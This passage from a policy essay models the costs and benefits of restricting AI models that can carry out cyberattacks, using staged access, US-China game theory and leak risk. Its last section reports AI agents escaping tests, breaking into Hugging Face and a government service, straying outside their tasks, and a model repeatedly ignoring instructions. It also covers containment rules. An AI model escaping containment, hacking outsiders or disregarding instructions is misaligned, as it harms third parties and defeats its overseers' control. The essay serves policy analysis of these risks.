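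Others oppose restriction because it distracts from defence. Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* that controls like those on Mythos and Fable can only be temporary. They want the government to measure how exposed its systems are, test how they perform under attack and shorten recovery times. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) also notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from CISA's 2027 budget while tightening control over models.

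But Washington could do both. The June order cost the government very little, so dropping it would not have paid for new equipment at a single water company. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary limit may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind. Its stronger objection is that if restriction becomes normal, a few companies and agencies will decide who may use the best models. Officials could also use that power to punish a company they dislike, as some people suspected in June.

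These costs belong in C, along with the effect on competition with China. The Stimson Center warns that countries that fear losing American models overnight may choose Chinese ones, and Chinese companies are already using that fear. According to Baptista and Chen, when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that maintainers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, not just a few closed companies.

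A short restriction probably does much less harm than a long one, because customers seldom rebuild their systems over a few weeks' interruption. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, doubts that China is about to overtake the United States. He told Axios that China lacks the chips and data (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). American companies that warn about open-weight models would gain if governments restricted those models. Anthropic spent a record $1.97 million on lobbying in one quarter, partly to promote export controls and safety standards, according to Foreign Policy In Focus.

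### When another government has to restrict too

The value of s depends on what other governments do. If the United States restricts its developers while China lets its companies publish similar models, attackers can switch to the Chinese models. Suppose s is 0.8 if both governments restrict and 0.2 if only one does. A government that leaves its own companies alone while the other restricts still gains 20, because there are somewhat fewer attacks, and it loses nothing.

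| This government | The other government | Its result if D + C = 50 | Its result if D + C = 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts | Restricts | 30 | 15 |
| Restricts | Does not | −30 | −45 |
| Does not | Restricts | 20 | 20 |
| Does not | Does not | 0 | 0 |

When the costs are 50, two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither government could do better by changing course alone. If both restrict, each gets 30 and would get only 20 if it stopped. If neither restricts, each gets nothing and would lose 30 by restricting alone. The main problem is then trust. A government should restrict only if it thinks the other is more than 75 per cent likely to do the same, which is a lot of trust to expect between Washington and Beijing.

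When the costs rise to 65, trust is no longer enough. Each government would get 15 if both restricted but 20 if it let the other restrict alone, so each would cheat even though both prefer mutual restriction to doing nothing. To prevent this, they would need a penalty of more than 5 for cheating, for example by withholding chips or access to each other's markets. More generally, mutual restriction is stable only while D + C is less than 0.6L. A government that comes to fear larger attacks may therefore become willing to keep a deal.

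China has reasons for and against such a deal. Its companies had no early access to Mythos, so their systems may be full of flaws that American companies have already repaired, and Just Security expected this to make Beijing more eager to negotiate. But Chinese companies win users abroad by offering free models, which makes their C high. It would be easy to check whether a government had allowed a release, because releases are public, but nobody can undo one. A single release by either side would permanently lower s, at least for models of that level, so an agreement could only cover the next generation.

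### Giving defenders access first

Staged access is meant to keep s high and D low by giving selected defenders a new model before anyone else. Project Glasswing works this way, and OpenAI has a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In the two-year example, if staged access cuts D from 30 to 10, total costs fall to 30 and r needs to be only about 7 per cent instead of a third, which even defenders who are slow to install fixes might manage.

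| Policy | Effect on attackers | Effect on defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model from everyone | They lose it, but can use rival models | They all lose it |
| Vetted organisations get it first | They lose it unless a member leaks access | Members gain, everyone else waits |
| Sell it to the public with safeguards | They have to find a way round the safeguards | Filters block some legitimate work |
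| Publish the weights after a short delay | They wait a few weeks, then have it permanently | Partners get a brief head start, then everyone can use it |

Z.ai also staged access to GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's security controls. Selected security partners used the model during that time. Two weeks is long enough to help the makers of a browser that updates weekly, but far too short for a factory that installs updates quarterly. The delay was also the last control Z.ai had, since people can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model.

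The June executive order's voluntary period of up to 30 days is longer than Z.ai's two weeks and shorter than Anthropic's five months. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* supports a 30-day government review before release, and recommends that Congress pay for repairs at small businesses, local utilities and open-source projects. The money may matter more than the length of the review, because a utility with nobody to install the updates can't use a month of warning.

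Deciding who gets access is the hardest part. IAPS noted in April that Glasswing seemed to leave out the major makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric, whose products run power stations and factories. Anthropic has since added many members, which may have reduced the problem. Anthropic had also promised $100 million in credits for using the model but only $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, although most commercial software depends on open-source code. Just Security reported that European allies felt sidelined and wondered why an American company was making decisions about their security.

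Admitting more members lowers D but raises the chance of a leak. If each member had a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5 per cent with 50 members and 18 per cent with 200. The company can cut off a leaked account once it notices, so a leak is far less serious than losing the model itself. For hospitals and utilities the extra risk is probably worth it, since an attack on them could kill people.

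Staged access would also have to work in an emergency. Hugging Face needed a model that would read attack commands as soon as it found the intrusion, and a scheme that took weeks to approve new members would not have helped. Developers could approve incident responders in advance, loosen the filters for them, and log everything they do. This would help defenders without selling the same abilities to the public.

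### When the developer's own agents do the damage

The calculation so far assumes that someone outside the company misuses its model. In the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's own agents were the attackers, and nobody had to buy or steal anything. If E is the expected harm from a developer's escaped agents and t is the share of that harm a measure prevents, the measure is worth taking when sL + tE is greater than D + C.

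A ban on selling the model does not address E, so t is zero. The ban could increase the danger, because a company that cannot sell a model may spend longer testing it, often with the safeguards switched off. A longer government review before release carries the same risk, as AISI found when agents it was testing strayed outside their task.

A rule about testing works differently because its benefit does not depend on s. Suppose that E is 40 and the government requires dangerous tests to run on isolated machines, with someone watching who must stop the test at the first warning. If this prevents 90 per cent of the harm and costs 15 in total, the net gain is 21. A criminal who loses one model can switch to another, but agents that never get out of the test cannot attack anyone, whatever Z.ai has published.

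For the same reason, a government can act without waiting for its rivals. The United States would gain from keeping American agents contained even if China did nothing. That gain depends partly on where the damage would fall. Some could fall abroad, as it did when an OpenAI model entered an Australian government service. If three quarters of the damage would hit other countries, the benefit at home drops to 9, which is less than the cost of 15. Foreign governments would then have to give the United States a reason to act, for example by making American companies pay for the damage they cause abroad.

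Such a rule would have to cover more than one company. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers had all revealed cases of agents escaping from tests and hacking outsiders. The same accident could happen to anyone who runs an open-weight model as an agent. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. It also reports that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. If the model escaped from a bank's own security test, Z.ai could not switch it off, and the rule would help only if it applied to the bank.
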